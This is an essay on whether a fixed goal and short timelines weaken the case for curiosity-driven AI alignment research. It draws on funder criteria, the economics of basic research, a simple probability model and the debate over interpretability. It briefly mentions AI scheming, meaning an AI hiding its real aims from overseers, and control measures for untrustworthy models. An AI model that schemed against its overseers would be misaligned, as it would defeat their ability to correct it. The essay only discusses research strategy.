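# Whether a fixed goal and short timelines defeat the serendipity argument for alignment research

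## The serendipity argument and why it is disputed for alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems reliably act as their developers or users intend, or according to good values. These aims differ, because a system could faithfully carry out bad intentions, and researchers disagree about which of them "alignment" should cover. Funders mostly mean the first. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funds alignment research, defines alignment in *The Alignment Project* as developing AI systems that operate according to "our goals", without unintended or harmful behaviour. Alignment is distinct from capabilities, which are what AI systems are able to do. A system may be very good at writing software and still use that skill for things nobody asked for.

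Alignment researchers and funders disagree about how fully researchers should have to explain in advance how their work will help. Some point to the history of science, in which curiosity-driven research has often proved useful in ways nobody predicted. Others reply that alignment is a specific problem that people may have to solve within years, and that happy accidents across all of science are a poor reason to expect one here.

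### Directed and undirected research

Statisticians already use a distinction close to the one at issue. The OECD's Frascati Manual (2015), the international standard for measuring research and development, defines basic research as work that aims primarily at new knowledge of the foundations of things, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research has a specific practical objective. Eurostat's *Glossary:Basic research* (2021) separates pure basic research from the rest, which is usually called oriented basic research and which its sponsors expect to help with some recognised problem.

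In the dispute over alignment, undirected research means work that people choose out of curiosity or for its scientific interest, with no stated practical goal, which makes it close to pure basic research. Directed research is work that people choose because they expect it to help reach a stated goal, so it includes oriented basic research as well as engineering. A directed researcher's target is the problem they are trying to solve, which may be alignment as a whole or a subproblem such as detecting when a model is lying.

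Whether research is directed or undirected depends on why the researcher chose it. A theorem about learning algorithms is directed research if its author proved it to predict how AI systems will behave in new situations, and undirected if the author just found it interesting, even if the resulting paper would be word for word the same. Theoretical research can therefore be either directed or undirected.

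### What funders and colleagues ask for

A theory of change is an explicit account of how a piece of work would lead to a desired outcome. The term comes from charity evaluation. NPC's *Theory of change* (2018), a guide from a British charity consultancy, says that UK charities had seen the phrase as American jargon a decade earlier, but that by then more and more funders were asking for one. It describes a theory of change as a path from needs to activities to outcomes to impact. Effective Thesis, in *Theory of Change for High Impact Research*, applies the idea to choosing a thesis topic. It adds the practical questions of who would have to act differently for the change to happen and how the work could influence them.

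The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project that illustrates this demand. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions the training will settle on. The behaviour of their alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, is meant to follow a known probability distribution. The theory of change is roughly that, if the method works at a meaningful scale, developers can better anticipate how training will turn out. They may then be able to steer it towards aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. Any of these steps could fail, and the researchers plan to test whether predictability does give practical control. Without the steps about steering,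 the project would still be respectable work on optimisation, but an alignment fund would have no particular reason to pay for it.

People differ in how firmly they insist on such an account. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, made it compulsory. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes a cohort of 63 scholars who each had to submit a research plan containing a threat model (an account of how AI might cause harm), a theory of change for addressing it, and a project to put the theory into practice. Ten former participants graded the plans, and many scholars reused parts of them in grant applications. The UK AI Security Institute came close to the same rule. It received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101, had those applicants work with its staff to "sharpen their theory of change", and funded 60. *The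 Alignment Project Application Guidance*, published by the institute, lists tangible outputs and "pathways for impact" among the criteria.

Some other funders are less strict about requiring a theory of change. ARM Fund, which supports work on reducing AI risk, lists a clear theory of change first among its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*, but says it will still fund sufficiently good projects whose case for impact is vaguer. In *Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines asks how directly a proposal addresses important problems in model safety, which is effectively a request for a theory of change. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research worth about $40 million, told applicants only that they might be asked to connect their proposals to two scenarios that worried the funder. The call also sought fundamental research towards a more principled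 theory of how AI systems behave. But for its most open-ended category, entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, Open Philanthropy said it would set a high bar and required proposals to be clear about how they would avoid or mitigate scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its overseers.

A theory of change can be very loose. In its annual review of technical AI safety, Arb Research gives one for most of the research agendas it lists. One agenda is to collect oddities in language models, such as "glitch tokens", fragments of text that set off bizarre output. Its theory of change is that pathological cases may be key to a theory of how models think and generalise, much as the study of aphasia has been for cognitive science. Someone who collected such oddities purely for fun could give the same theory of change without changing their work. How much of a burden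 it is for curious researchers to state a theory of change therefore depends heavily on how strictly funders judge it. There may be a burden even so. Arb Research concedes that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", although it tries to include early-stage work that is hard to explain.

Colleagues as well as funders ask for theories of change. For instance, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a Google DeepMind team's approach, in which focused projects begin with a theory of change and a proxy task. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models, used to check progress towards a goal that nobody can yet test directly. The approach also leaves room for exploration.

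### The argument

The case against such demands is older than alignment research. In 2008 David King, a former science adviser to the British government, suggested that the UK cut back on space research and basic physics to concentrate on more immediate problems such as climate change. The astronomer Martin Rees objected in a reply that Physics Today excerpted in *We must not limit the scope of scientific research* (2008). He wrote that the applications of basic research "can't be foreseen, even by the pioneers who open up new fields", and cited Faraday, whose work on electromagnetism made the electric generator possible, as one example.

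Applied to alignment, the serendipity argument runs:

1. Undirected research has often turned out to be very useful.
2. In many of these cases nobody could have said beforehand what the use would be.
3. A rule that researchers must say in advance how their work will help would have prevented much of this research, and the loss would have outweighed whatever the rule saved.
4. Alignment research resembles the research in premises 1 to 3: its useful results will also come unforeseeably, and such a rule would cost it just as much.
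5. Therefore alignment researchers should not have to say in advance how their work will help.

Hardly anyone denies that curiosity has led to unforeseen benefits. The claim about the balance of losses and savings is harder to establish, because a list of successes leaves out the undirected projects that came to nothing and the directed projects that the same money could have funded. Even if the history is entirely as the argument requires, the conclusion about alignment still needs premise 4, that a record compiled over every goal science has served carries over to one particular goal. This premise is not a historical claim.

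Rees did not need so strong a claim. Climate change was also a single urgent problem, and he replied to King that basic science and work on public problems are not "either/or" options. That is a reason to keep funding basic physics, but not a reason to expect that physicists following their curiosity would fix the climate.

### How people make the argument about alignment

The argument usually appears in comments of a few paragraphs on the internet forums where much of the discussion of alignment takes place. One version starts from a view attributed to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, that fields which aim directly at real-world problems usually make little progress. The examples are twentieth-century physicists, who pursued highly theoretical questions and accumulated a great deal of knowledge, and nutrition researchers, who ask what people should eat and therefore neglect the fundamental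 work that a better answer would depend on. On this view, a good portion of alignment researchers should be free of any specific theory of change, because a researcher who keeps asking whether the work really helps may end up doing nothing.

The comparison between nutrition and physics is only suggestive. Nutrition is hard to study for reasons unrelated to its practical aims, such as how few people will keep to an assigned diet for years, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those reasons from the effect of the aims. The serendipity argument also has exceptions that its supporters sometimes forget, so it isn't a general exemption for curiosity-driven work. Curiosity has led some virologists to run dangerous experiments on viruses while questions about airborne transmission got too little attention. By analogy, alignment work that is likely to increase capabilities substantially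 should need a clear theory of change, and some people should start from the goal and work backwards.

Another version of the argument is that people in the field underestimate serendipity, especially because alignment is preparadigmatic, a term from Kuhn's account of science for a field whose members do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. On this view, would-be alignment researchers should learn functional programming, design compilers or become expert in embedded systems, instead of only studying the insides of machine learning models and reading one another's papers, because this is how people become capable. This is strictly an argument about training people. It therefore avoids part of the usual criticism, that a lucky result may help with the wrong problem, because a skilled engineer can change problems. But acquiring the skill takes years, so a deadline counts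 against this version too.

Shimi (2022) makes a related point in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*. Shimi would not bet on any current alignment proposal but thinks the field is making progress, because research often advances by building on ideas that look unpromising. This supports patience with weak-looking proposals, but it lends little support to research with no aim, because the proposals are all about alignment. Some alignment researchers go further and hold that planning from a theory of change itself steers people away from important discoveries.

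The opposing view appears in the same places. *Part 2*, a post about research culture on the forum LessWrong, complains that being urged to sit down and work out how to align a superintelligence had left its author doing nothing, or something only tangentially related. A commenter agreed that experiments matter but are not always possible. The commenter wrote that turning to something else in those cases does not help with this particular problem except as "part of the rising tide of basic research that can't be aimed".

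### The objection, the reply and what each version risks

That remark is a short version of the fixed-goal objection. Critics say that the famous benefits of undirected research served a great many different goals, so the share that would help with any one goal chosen in advance, such as alignment, may be tiny. They add that advanced AI may arrive within years, while the practical uses of basic research often take decades to appear.

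Defenders of the serendipity argument reply that nobody yet knows what solving alignment consists of, so directed researchers have no fixed target and may spend their few years on the wrong problem. They say that research that ignores today's guesses about the target therefore loses little and may reveal what the target is.

The reply has some support among people who help to run directed programmes. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and advises the UK institute's fund, says on the fund's website that the general goals of alignment may be simple to state but that making them concrete will take a lot of research. He endorses a fund that asks for theories of change, so evidently a person can grant that the target is vague and still want researchers to explain how they hope to approach it.

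The force of the objection depends on what the serendipity argument is meant to prove. It does little against the most modest conclusion, that some undirected work should get funding. Even a small chance of a useful surprise can justify a small part of a budget, provided that the best directed projects already have money and would gain little from more. To defeat this version, a critic has to show that undirected results almost never help with alignment, or that nearly all of them would come too late. A funder who accepts this version can still have its own theory of change. It pays able people to follow their curiosity because it expects the field to need results that nobody can yet specify, though the researchers themselves need not think about that.

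The numbered argument concludes the much stronger claim that *no researcher should have to give a theory of change*. If few curiosity-driven projects bear on alignment, asking for a theory of change is an easy way to find the ones that do. A funder that never asked would have no way to tell alignment research from any other research, and no reason to prefer it. Defenders of the exemption have to show either that the answers are worthless, because researchers cannot foresee how their work will matter, or that having to answer makes the work worse.

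Finally, some people seem to believe that undirected work is the best route to alignment. The objection is strongest against this version, because undirected research would have to do better than research aimed at the problem, and do so before a certain date. It could do that if directed researchers were very likely to be aiming at the wrong thing, so this version depends almost entirely on the reply to the objection.

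Four questions decide the matter, and the first three involve quantities that can stand in a simple model.

1. **How often does undirected research reach a chosen target?** The quantity here is the hit rate, *q*: the share of useful results from undirected research that help with one target picked beforehand. Science as a whole could owe an enormous amount to curiosity while *q* for alignment was close to zero.
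2. **Does anyone know the target?** Let *p* be the chance that the subproblem which directed researchers have chosen is one whose solution is needed. A low *p* weakens the case for directed work, but it does nothing by itself to raise *q*.
3. **How much time is there?** The deadline, *T*, is the number of years left before AI systems arrive for which alignment must already work, and people who speak of "short timelines" mean that *T* is small. The lag, *L*, is the number of years between starting a piece of research and its first practical use. Research with an *L* greater than *T* comes too late, however good it is.
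4. **Can AI do the remaining work?** If AI systems can take a half-finished idea and carry it through to a working method, *L* shrinks, and research that looked too slow may arrive in time. The same systems could speed up directed research as well, and they could speed up AI development itself, which would shorten *T*.

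## The case that one goal and a deadline defeat the argument

Critics of the serendipity argument mainly attack premise 4, the claim that the record of curiosity-driven research carries over to alignment. Their best support is the old point in economics that the value of unpredictable research to a sponsor depends on how many different things the sponsor wants.

### Why basic research suits sponsors with many interests

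Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, made this point in 1959 in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research". He argued that successful basic research often has practical value in many fields. Nobody can tell in advance which fields these will be, so a company in a single line of business can expect to have no use for much of what its scientists find. A company with "fingers in many pies" is more likely to have a use for it.

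*Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes Nelson's example of nylon. Carothers's work on long-chain molecules at Du Pont began with no practical objective. Du Pont paid for it because the field was new and it believed that "any new chemical breakthrough would probably be of value to the company". It sold many kinds of chemical product, so it didn't need to know which kind the research would help. If Du Pont had wanted only a better paint, the same research would have been a poor bet, even though it would still have led to nylon.

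The laser is a more recent example. Akcigit and colleagues date its use in printers to 1969, fibre-optic communications to 1970, bar code scanners to 1974, vision correction surgery to 1987 and DVD players to 1995. A sponsor who would have accepted any of these uses had one by 1969, but a sponsor interested only in eyesight had to wait another eighteen years. None of the listed uses would have helped a sponsor who wanted a better fertiliser.

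Akcigit and colleagues also tested Nelson's idea. If it is right, companies that work in more industries should put relatively more money into basic research, because they can use more of the results. The French research ministry surveys companies that do research and have more than 20 employees about how much they spend on basic and applied research. The economists matched the answers for 2000 to 2006 with records of the industries each company worked in, including through other companies in the same ownership group, which gave them 13,708 observations, each covering one company in one year. On a coarse classification of industries, nearly 44% of the companies worked in only one, and the average was two.

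The ratio of basic to applied research spending rose with the number of industries a company was in, even among companies of the same size. Akcigit and colleagues say that one more industry is associated with a ratio about three percentage points higher, an increase of half over the average for single-industry companies. This looks slightly too high given their own estimate. Their regression uses the logarithm of the number of industries and has a coefficient of 0.032, so moving from one industry to two should add about 2.2 points, or a bit over a third. The coefficient fell to about 0.025 when they controlled for differences between industries, and barely changed when they also controlled for the company's research areas or its earlier patents.

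Companies might instead have spread into new industries *because* they were good at basic research, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, Akcigit and colleagues used the French nationalisations of the 1980s, when the state merged often unrelated companies into large national champions. Companies in which the state had held a stake in the mid-1980s worked in about 1.5 more industries in the 2000s. When the economists used only the differences in breadth that this history predicts, the coefficient rose to between 0.070 and 0.085. That estimate is right only if state ownership in the 1980s did not affect basic research in the 2000s by some other route. They checked the state's current stake, public subsidies and links with universities, and none of these explained the result. But a national champion could also have inherited a large laboratory and a habit of funding it.

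So companies seem to behave as Nelson predicted, although their spending only shows what managers expected to gain. Companies can also direct their basic research toward fields that interest them, so it is not quite undirected. Akcigit and colleagues' model of the economy reflects this: a basic discovery always has a use in the industry it was meant for, and further uses turn up at random in other industries. A company that works in *m* of the economy's *M* industries can expect to benefit from *m*/*M* of these further uses. Fully undirected research has only the random uses, so a sponsor with one interest out of 500 equally likely ones could expect to use 1 result in 500.

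The same reasoning explains why governments should pay for basic research. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that companies fail to capture 68% of the benefits that basic research brings to other industries. They calculate that if the state could tell basic from applied research, it should subsidise basic research at 49% and applied research at 11%. A government cares about every industry, so it loses nothing when a discovery helps an unexpected one. Cases like Faraday's electromagnetism are good evidence that such a sponsor should fund basic research. An alignment fund is close to the opposite extreme because it has a single goal, like a company with one product.

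Nelson later qualified the 1959 picture, which helps the defenders of curiosity a little. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) stood by most of the paper but regretted half accepting that basic researchers take little notice of practical uses. Research on the history of the transistor had changed Nelson's mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories had built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and this puzzle led Shockley to important theoretical work. By 2006 Nelson thought that most modern science takes place in fields with a practical purpose, such as oncology or computer science, and that technology draws mostly on those fields.

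If so, science has no single hit rate. A curious computer scientist is much more likely to help with alignment than a curious astronomer. But a funder who picks computer science over astronomy for the sake of alignment is already using a rough theory of change.

### What a deadline does to the odds

Critics add a deadline to Nelson's point about breadth. The following model is a reconstruction of what their argument requires, using illustrative numbers that nobody has measured.

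Suppose the undirected research started each year eventually leads to λ results that are useful for some goal, and a share *q* of these help with alignment. If the results are independent of one another, those that help with alignment arrive at random, at an average rate of λ*q* a year. This is a Poisson process, which Akcigit and colleagues also use to model the arrival of innovations.

With a lag of *L* years, only the work that researchers start in the first *T* − *L* years counts. On average it yields λ*q*(*T* − *L*) hits. When a Poisson process has an average of μ events, the chance of no event at all is exp(−μ). The chance of at least one hit by the deadline is therefore

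1 − exp(−λ*q*(*T* − *L*))

provided that *T* is greater than *L*. Otherwise it is zero.

Now let λ be 50 results a year, *q* be 1/500 and *L* be three years. Hits then come once a decade on average.

| Years to the deadline (*T*) | Useful results in time, for any goal (average) | Results in time that help alignment (average) | Chance of at least one that helps alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,350 | 2.7 | 93% |
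| 10 | 350 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 4 | 50 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Undirected research is a good bet for alignment if there are thirty years left and a poor one if there are five. In both cases it is practically certain to produce something useful for some goal. A historian looking back on the five-year case would find about a hundred useful results and could correctly conclude that undirected research is productive. But in four out of five such cases, none of those results would have helped with alignment in time.

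The number of goals matters as much as the time available. A sponsor with ten goals, each with the same small hit rate, would have an 86% chance of helping at least one within five years. An alignment fund with five years left would need 13.5 times as much undirected research, or a hit rate of about 1 in 37, to get back to a 93% chance.

A short deadline also makes the chance much more sensitive to delays. If the lag were four years instead of three, the chance would barely change with thirty years to go, but it would drop from 18% to 10% with five years to go.

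A low hit rate also affects whether funders should require a theory of change. Suppose that this requirement lets through half of the work that would help alignment and a twentieth of the rest. The hit rate among approved projects then rises from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 51, nearly ten times better, although half the hits are lost. A fund with a fixed budget should accept that loss if there are enough projects to choose from. But if premise 2 of the serendipity argument is right and nobody can foresee which work will help, the requirement lets through hits no more often than other work. The hit rate stays at 1 in 500, and the requirement only adds paperwork. The case for it therefore depends on researchers having some idea of what their work is good for.

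### What the model leaves out

Real discoveries are not independent, and they often come in clusters because one opens up a field and others follow. If hits came in groups of five but their average number stayed the same, the chance of getting any would fall to 42% with thirty years left and to 4% with five years left.

The model also assumes that one hit is enough. If alignment needed two, the chance would be 75% with thirty years left and less than 2% with five, so short timelines are especially bad for a problem with several parts. But counting hits ignores that some discoveries matter vastly more than others. A single great one could be worth more than everything that directed researchers achieve, and that possibility is probably a large part of what attracts people to undirected research.

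Assuming a fixed lag is too pessimistic when time is short. If every result took exactly five years to become useful, a five-year deadline would leave no chance of success. If half the results took one year and half took nine, the average lag would still be five years, but the chance would be 18%, all of it from the quick half. Defenders of undirected research therefore only need to show that some of it becomes useful quickly.

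A more basic objection is that nobody could know λ or *q*. Nelson came to hold something like this view. In the 2006 essay, Nelson criticises economists who put tidy probabilities on research outcomes, because in many real cases the people involved "did not even imagine the path that actually unfolded". If they did not imagine the path, they could hardly have given its probability.

This is a good reason to distrust any particular figure, including the 18%, but it weakens the comparison between cases less. For any positive λ and *q*, having fewer goals or less time lowers the chance of a hit. A critic can therefore say that the history of science makes undirected research look better for alignment than it is, but not by how much. Whether such research is a bad bet or just a less good one depends on the actual numbers.

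### Results that bring the deadline closer

The model above assumes that a result that misses alignment is useless to an alignment fund but does no harm. Some critics think this is too generous, because research can also make AI more capable. A result that does so may bring advanced AI closer and leave everyone who works on alignment with less time. Undirected research could then be worse than no research, which is impossible in the model.

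One argument for this starts with how little developers know about how their models produce outputs. They would need to know much more to control what a model aims for. They will probably find a mess of accidents and improvised tricks inside, as in most complicated systems. Anyone who untangles it well enough to see what the AI is aiming for will also see where it wastes effort, which is easier to correct than its aims. So capabilities improve first, and alignment is always catching up. People who find this convincing tend to conclude that a pause for more alignment research isn't enough and that the world should stop building more capable AI altogether.

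The claim that understanding a technology helps people improve it is easier to support than the claim that capabilities benefit *before* alignment does. Nelson wrote in 2006 that a strong body of science enlarges the area in which an inventor can see which paths are promising, and this helps inventors whatever the scientists had in mind. The profit motive gives some reason to expect that capabilities will benefit first. *The Economics of Invention*, Nelson's 1959 survey of the literature, stressed that perceived profit strongly motivates invention. If a discovery about neural networks could serve either purpose, and more capable models are what sells, companies will probably exploit it for capabilities first. This is an inference from Nelson's general point, and it would fail if customers came to demand reliability as much as ability.

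Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has produced some actual cases. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists several:

- In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace an image classifier's decisions back to parts of the image, and used it to find a better classifier.
- Researchers discovered "induction heads", components of a language model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. This led to improvements in a rival type of model.
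- The discovery of register tokens, which are extra blank inputs that a model can use for intermediate work, improved models that process images.

The essay presents these cases to defend interpretability against people who think it has contributed little to progress in AI. To someone who worries about deadlines, they look more like a reason to object to it, since faster progress leaves less time for alignment research. Still, a better image classifier in 2013 is weak evidence about how much sooner advanced AI will arrive. And if the sceptics are right that interpretability has contributed little, it can't have brought advanced AI much closer either.

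Suppose that one useful result in 50 speeds up AI, ten times the share that helps alignment, and that each of these brings the deadline forward by a month. With five years left, about two would come into use, and the deadline would arrive two months sooner. The chance that undirected research helps alignment would fall only from 18% to 17%. But everybody else working on alignment would also lose those two months. That could easily be the larger loss, and a fund that counts only its own successes would miss it.

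Critics also argue from history that open-ended curiosity helped create the problem alignment researchers now have to solve, since it was arguably the main force behind AI until commercial motives took over in recent years. For this reason, one critic would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity. Part of the worry is that some dangers are hard to notice or explain. If researchers solve the more obvious problems because they find them interesting, developers may feel reassured and go ahead with the others unsolved.

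A defender of curiosity has replied that this blames the wrong motive. On this account, AI researchers in the field's first decades were trying to understand cognition. With the rise of deep learning, and especially of progress from ever larger models, researchers put that aim aside to improve scores that anyone could measure. The danger would then come from their having given up on understanding. The defender admits that stories like this are easy to fit to events afterwards, but suggests a check. If the story is right, many researchers should have been reluctant to take up deep learning because it explained so little about how minds work.

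Even if they were, the reply has a problem, because people can chase scores with tools that came from curiosity. Neural networks began as simplified models of nerve cells, developed by people who wanted to understand the mind, and others later used them to chase scores. The reply does support the view that curiosity about intelligence is less dangerous than a race for higher scores. But an alignment fund isn't choosing between those two, and the critic claims only that curiosity has side effects a careful funder should consider.

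Other replies deny that alignment and capabilities are so closely connected. Understanding a model's large-scale tendencies and how training produces them may be enough to know that it will behave well in new situations, whereas rebuilding it as a more efficient machine would require detailed knowledge of its inner workings. If these are different kinds of knowledge, researchers could have much of the first without the second. Some people who plan safety research go further and claim that more than a dozen lines of work improve safety with little effect on capabilities. They may well be right, but a defender of undirected research can't easily use this claim, because a researcher who picks a topic from that list has already thought about what the work will lead to.

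A better reply is that directed research has the same fault. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* mentions worries about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and about evaluations, which test what models can do. People pursue both with safety in mind. The list also includes the role that AI safety activity played, to varying extents, in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. (Its writer does not think that safety work has been harmful on balance.) If directed research can speed up AI this much, then side effects on capabilities are a problem for alignment research in general. To use them against curiosity-driven research in particular, critics would have to show that it produces less alignment progress than directed research for each advance in capabilities. They could answer that a directed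 researcher can at least ask about side effects before starting, and drop a project that looks bad. That is an advantage, though the case of human feedback suggests that it is unreliable.

Undirected research far from AI, such as the study of medieval trade, is unlikely to bring the deadline closer, but it is equally unlikely to help with alignment. A lucky result is most likely to help in fields such as the study of how neural networks learn, where it is also most likely to make AI more capable. Defenders of undirected research who answer the complaint that it rarely helps alignment by pointing to work closer to AI therefore make it harder to answer the complaint that it advances capabilities.

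### What the objection leaves standing

The objection does serious damage to premise 4, and an alignment fund should value undirected research less than a government does.

It does not follow that the fund should prefer directed research. How good an 18% chance is depends on directed research's chance of success, which is not in the model. Directed researchers face the same deadline, have their own lags, and may have chosen the wrong subproblem. A critic who argues that alignment researchers should aim because undirected research will probably miss must also assume that those researchers know, at least roughly, where to aim.

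## The reply that the real target is not yet known

Defenders of the serendipity argument deny that alignment researchers know what to aim for. If they are right, directed research also fails most of the time, and critics have been comparing curiosity-driven research as it really is with an idealised version of planned research.

### Why a goal need not identify a problem

The reply usually relies on Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences mature. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn uses "paradigm" for an achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that wins over researchers from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to work on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* (2004), such an achievement suggests new puzzles and ways to approach them, and sets the standard for judging solutions.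 Researchers in a preparadigmatic field share no such achievement. They belong to competing schools and spend much of their energy arguing about fundamentals.

Researchers in the early eighteenth century wanted to understand electricity, but that goal didn't determine which experiments they should do. One group thought attraction and friction were basic, and put off research on conduction for as long as possible. Another thought electricity was a fluid that ran through conductors, so it began with conduction. Kuhn writes that without a paradigm, all the facts that might bear on a science are "likely to seem equally relevant".

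Practical goals can be even less helpful. In a later chapter, *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, Kuhn says that really pressing problems, such as curing cancer or designing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles at all, because they may have no solution. He compares them to a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes. Scientists can use a paradigm, but not a problem's importance, to choose problems they can expect to solve.

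"Align advanced AI" seems to be a goal of this kind. It doesn't specify whether to study the insides of models, the theory of learning, human values or something that has no name yet. A researcher can fully accept the goal and still have no good reason to choose one subproblem over another.

The label "preparadigmatic" fits some parts of the field better than others. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* applies it to agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason, because researchers there have no agreed concepts or methods. But it adds that they generally agree on a cluster of problems that need a paradigm. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* argues that the study of models' inner workings already has a paradigm, and that the second wave of research within it has entered a crisis. The reply can be a good argument only where much of alignment's target is still unknown, and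 how much is unknown in 2026 is a question of evidence.

### What researchers might not know

People who say that nobody knows how to solve alignment may mean that researchers can state the problem exactly but lack a solution. For centuries, mathematicians had no proof of Fermat's last theorem, but they knew exactly what a proof had to establish. This situation is normal in research and is no reason to abandon directed work. The chance *p* that directed researchers have chosen a subproblem that matters can be close to 1 even when they are far from a solution.

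Another possibility is that researchers would recognise success but don't know which subproblems stand in the way. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares 2018) summarises an analogy from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was working on alignment theory in 2018, in which people try to land on the Moon before they understand calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Everyone would recognise a landing, but engineers might spend years on stronger hulls when they needed a theory of motion. Here *p* is low, which supports the reply.

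Researchers might also not know what would count as success, in which case they can't yet write down the theorem they want to prove. For example, Soares notes that nobody needs to worry that a chess program such as Deep Blue will take over the world, however powerful its computer, because it considers only a chessboard. Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world, but it is hard to say what this means. It can't require an accurate picture of the world, because ancient people reasoned about the world without knowing that equations could describe it. Soares asks why a hunter-gatherer's confused thoughts about a forest full of spirits should count as a representation of reality when a chessboard doesn't, and suspects that the question is itself confused.

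A more radical version of this view is that alignment is not the sort of thing that can be solved. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares hoping for a solution to expecting a single paper called "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability", when people have to keep negotiating stability. A commenter answered that a system good at managing such things would be a solution in the sense that matters. Even if the essay is right, it gives little support to curiosity-driven research, because if alignment needs permanent management, a fund should presumably hire people to manage it.

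Only the second and third kinds of ignorance, about subproblems and about success, support the reply. Both come in degrees. A researcher who cannot define alignment in general can still be sure that a model that lies to its developers is not aligned.

### Research to remove confusion

MIRI built a research programme around what it calls deconfusion, which Soares describes as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gives the example of infinity. A ten-year-old wonders how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. Ordinary students can now avoid this confusion by learning concepts that Georg Cantor and other later mathematicians developed. Similarly, Maxwell turned hundreds of pages of Faraday's notes and diagrams into three lines of mathematics that others could build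 on.

MIRI hoped to do something similar for ideas such as "optimisation" and "aiming", and to pass the results to AI developers in time. Its theory of change is that developers who think clearly about what they are building are less likely to lose control of it. But this theory doesn't connect each piece of research to a particular failure.

MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018) defends this gap. The essay concludes a series on agents that are part of the world they reason about, whereas standard theories of rationality place the agent outside it. Its author worries that the basic concepts are wrong, not that future systems will cause a disaster by being "too Bayesian", and in most cases doesn't try to link a puzzle to a specific failure. Developers who rely on these concepts while building powerful systems would be in a bad position, and they are unlikely to find better ones by accident,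 since evolution produced human brains without any such understanding.

The essay also gives a practical reason for curiosity. Researchers who think only about impact feel a pull towards closure and may rely on shaky premises, while curious researchers are more likely to go back and check them. This is a good argument against asking for too detailed a theory of change too early, because an honest researcher may have to invent the details, but it doesn't justify having no theory of change. MIRI says that curiosity "isn't the ultimate reason" for choosing these problems. In a comment on *Embedded Agents*, the first part of the series, its author describes the work as having "one central curiosity based goalpost", which still implies a goal.

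The weakness of deconfusion is that people can't easily tell whether it is working. Soares lists some achievements, such as logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. He calls it a hint about how real-world AI reasoning might work, and concedes that most outsiders would find MIRI's research academically interesting but of no practical use. In late 2025 one sympathiser wrote that several people who had once pursued this ideal no longer thought it plausible, though the sympathiser disagreed with them. Their loss of confidence is still some evidence that such research is slow, and MIRI had said in 2018 that haste was essential.

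### Breakthroughs or engineering

The same sympathiser made one of the strongest recent statements of the reply, in response to the Google DeepMind team that starts its interpretability projects from a theory of change. The sympathiser argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, least of all before working out the theory. If they had considered only plans that could succeed within ten years, the resulting sense of scarcity might have kept them from finding anything.

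Newton and Darwin are good evidence that great scientists need not foresee how their work will affect the world, but poor evidence that they work without a target. Newton wanted to know what makes bodies move as they do, and could tell a good answer from a bad one. An alignment fund also needs to judge only whether a project will help with alignment, which is a much narrower question than how it will change the world.

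In the discussion that followed, the defender separated three kinds of work done in the name of AI safety. Some is mainly meant to persuade politicians or the heads of AI companies. Some takes an engineering approach to making models more aligned. The defender wanted more of a third kind, which they called science. It could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeds, would let people know in advance that an approach will work. Knowing in advance matters because developers may get only one attempt with a sufficiently powerful system.

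Another alignment researcher replied that engineering work, defined broadly enough to include much of academic science, produces the vast majority of progress, so anyone who thinks it can succeed should generally favour it. Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, or limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do, might prevent a catastrophe. Such measures would lower the risk without solving alignment, even if nobody knew beforehand whether they were enough.

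The defender claimed that engineering work reduces risk only if people get lucky, that it can also do harm, and that principled work is more reliably good. The defender did not claim that everyone will die unless somebody understands intelligence from first principles. The critic thought that any part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but that engineering work still does substantial good on average.

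So the two mainly disagree about how much partial measures help, and hardly disagree about curiosity. Directed researchers don't have to find a single correct target if many separate measures each remove some of the risk, but they may well be working on the wrong things if alignment requires a deep theory. But research that seeks a deep theory of intelligence *because* alignment needs one is also directed research.

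### Curiosity with a question in mind

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, also responded to the DeepMind team, urging interpretability researchers to ask what it means to think, even if there is no practical reason to answer. The essay compares this to Galileo's use of the telescope. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which were very useful. In 1609 Galileo, who had heard of a Dutch spyglass, built his own and improved its magnification from three times to twenty. Venice's senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed the telescope at the sky, without a practical reason, and discovered moons around Jupiter.

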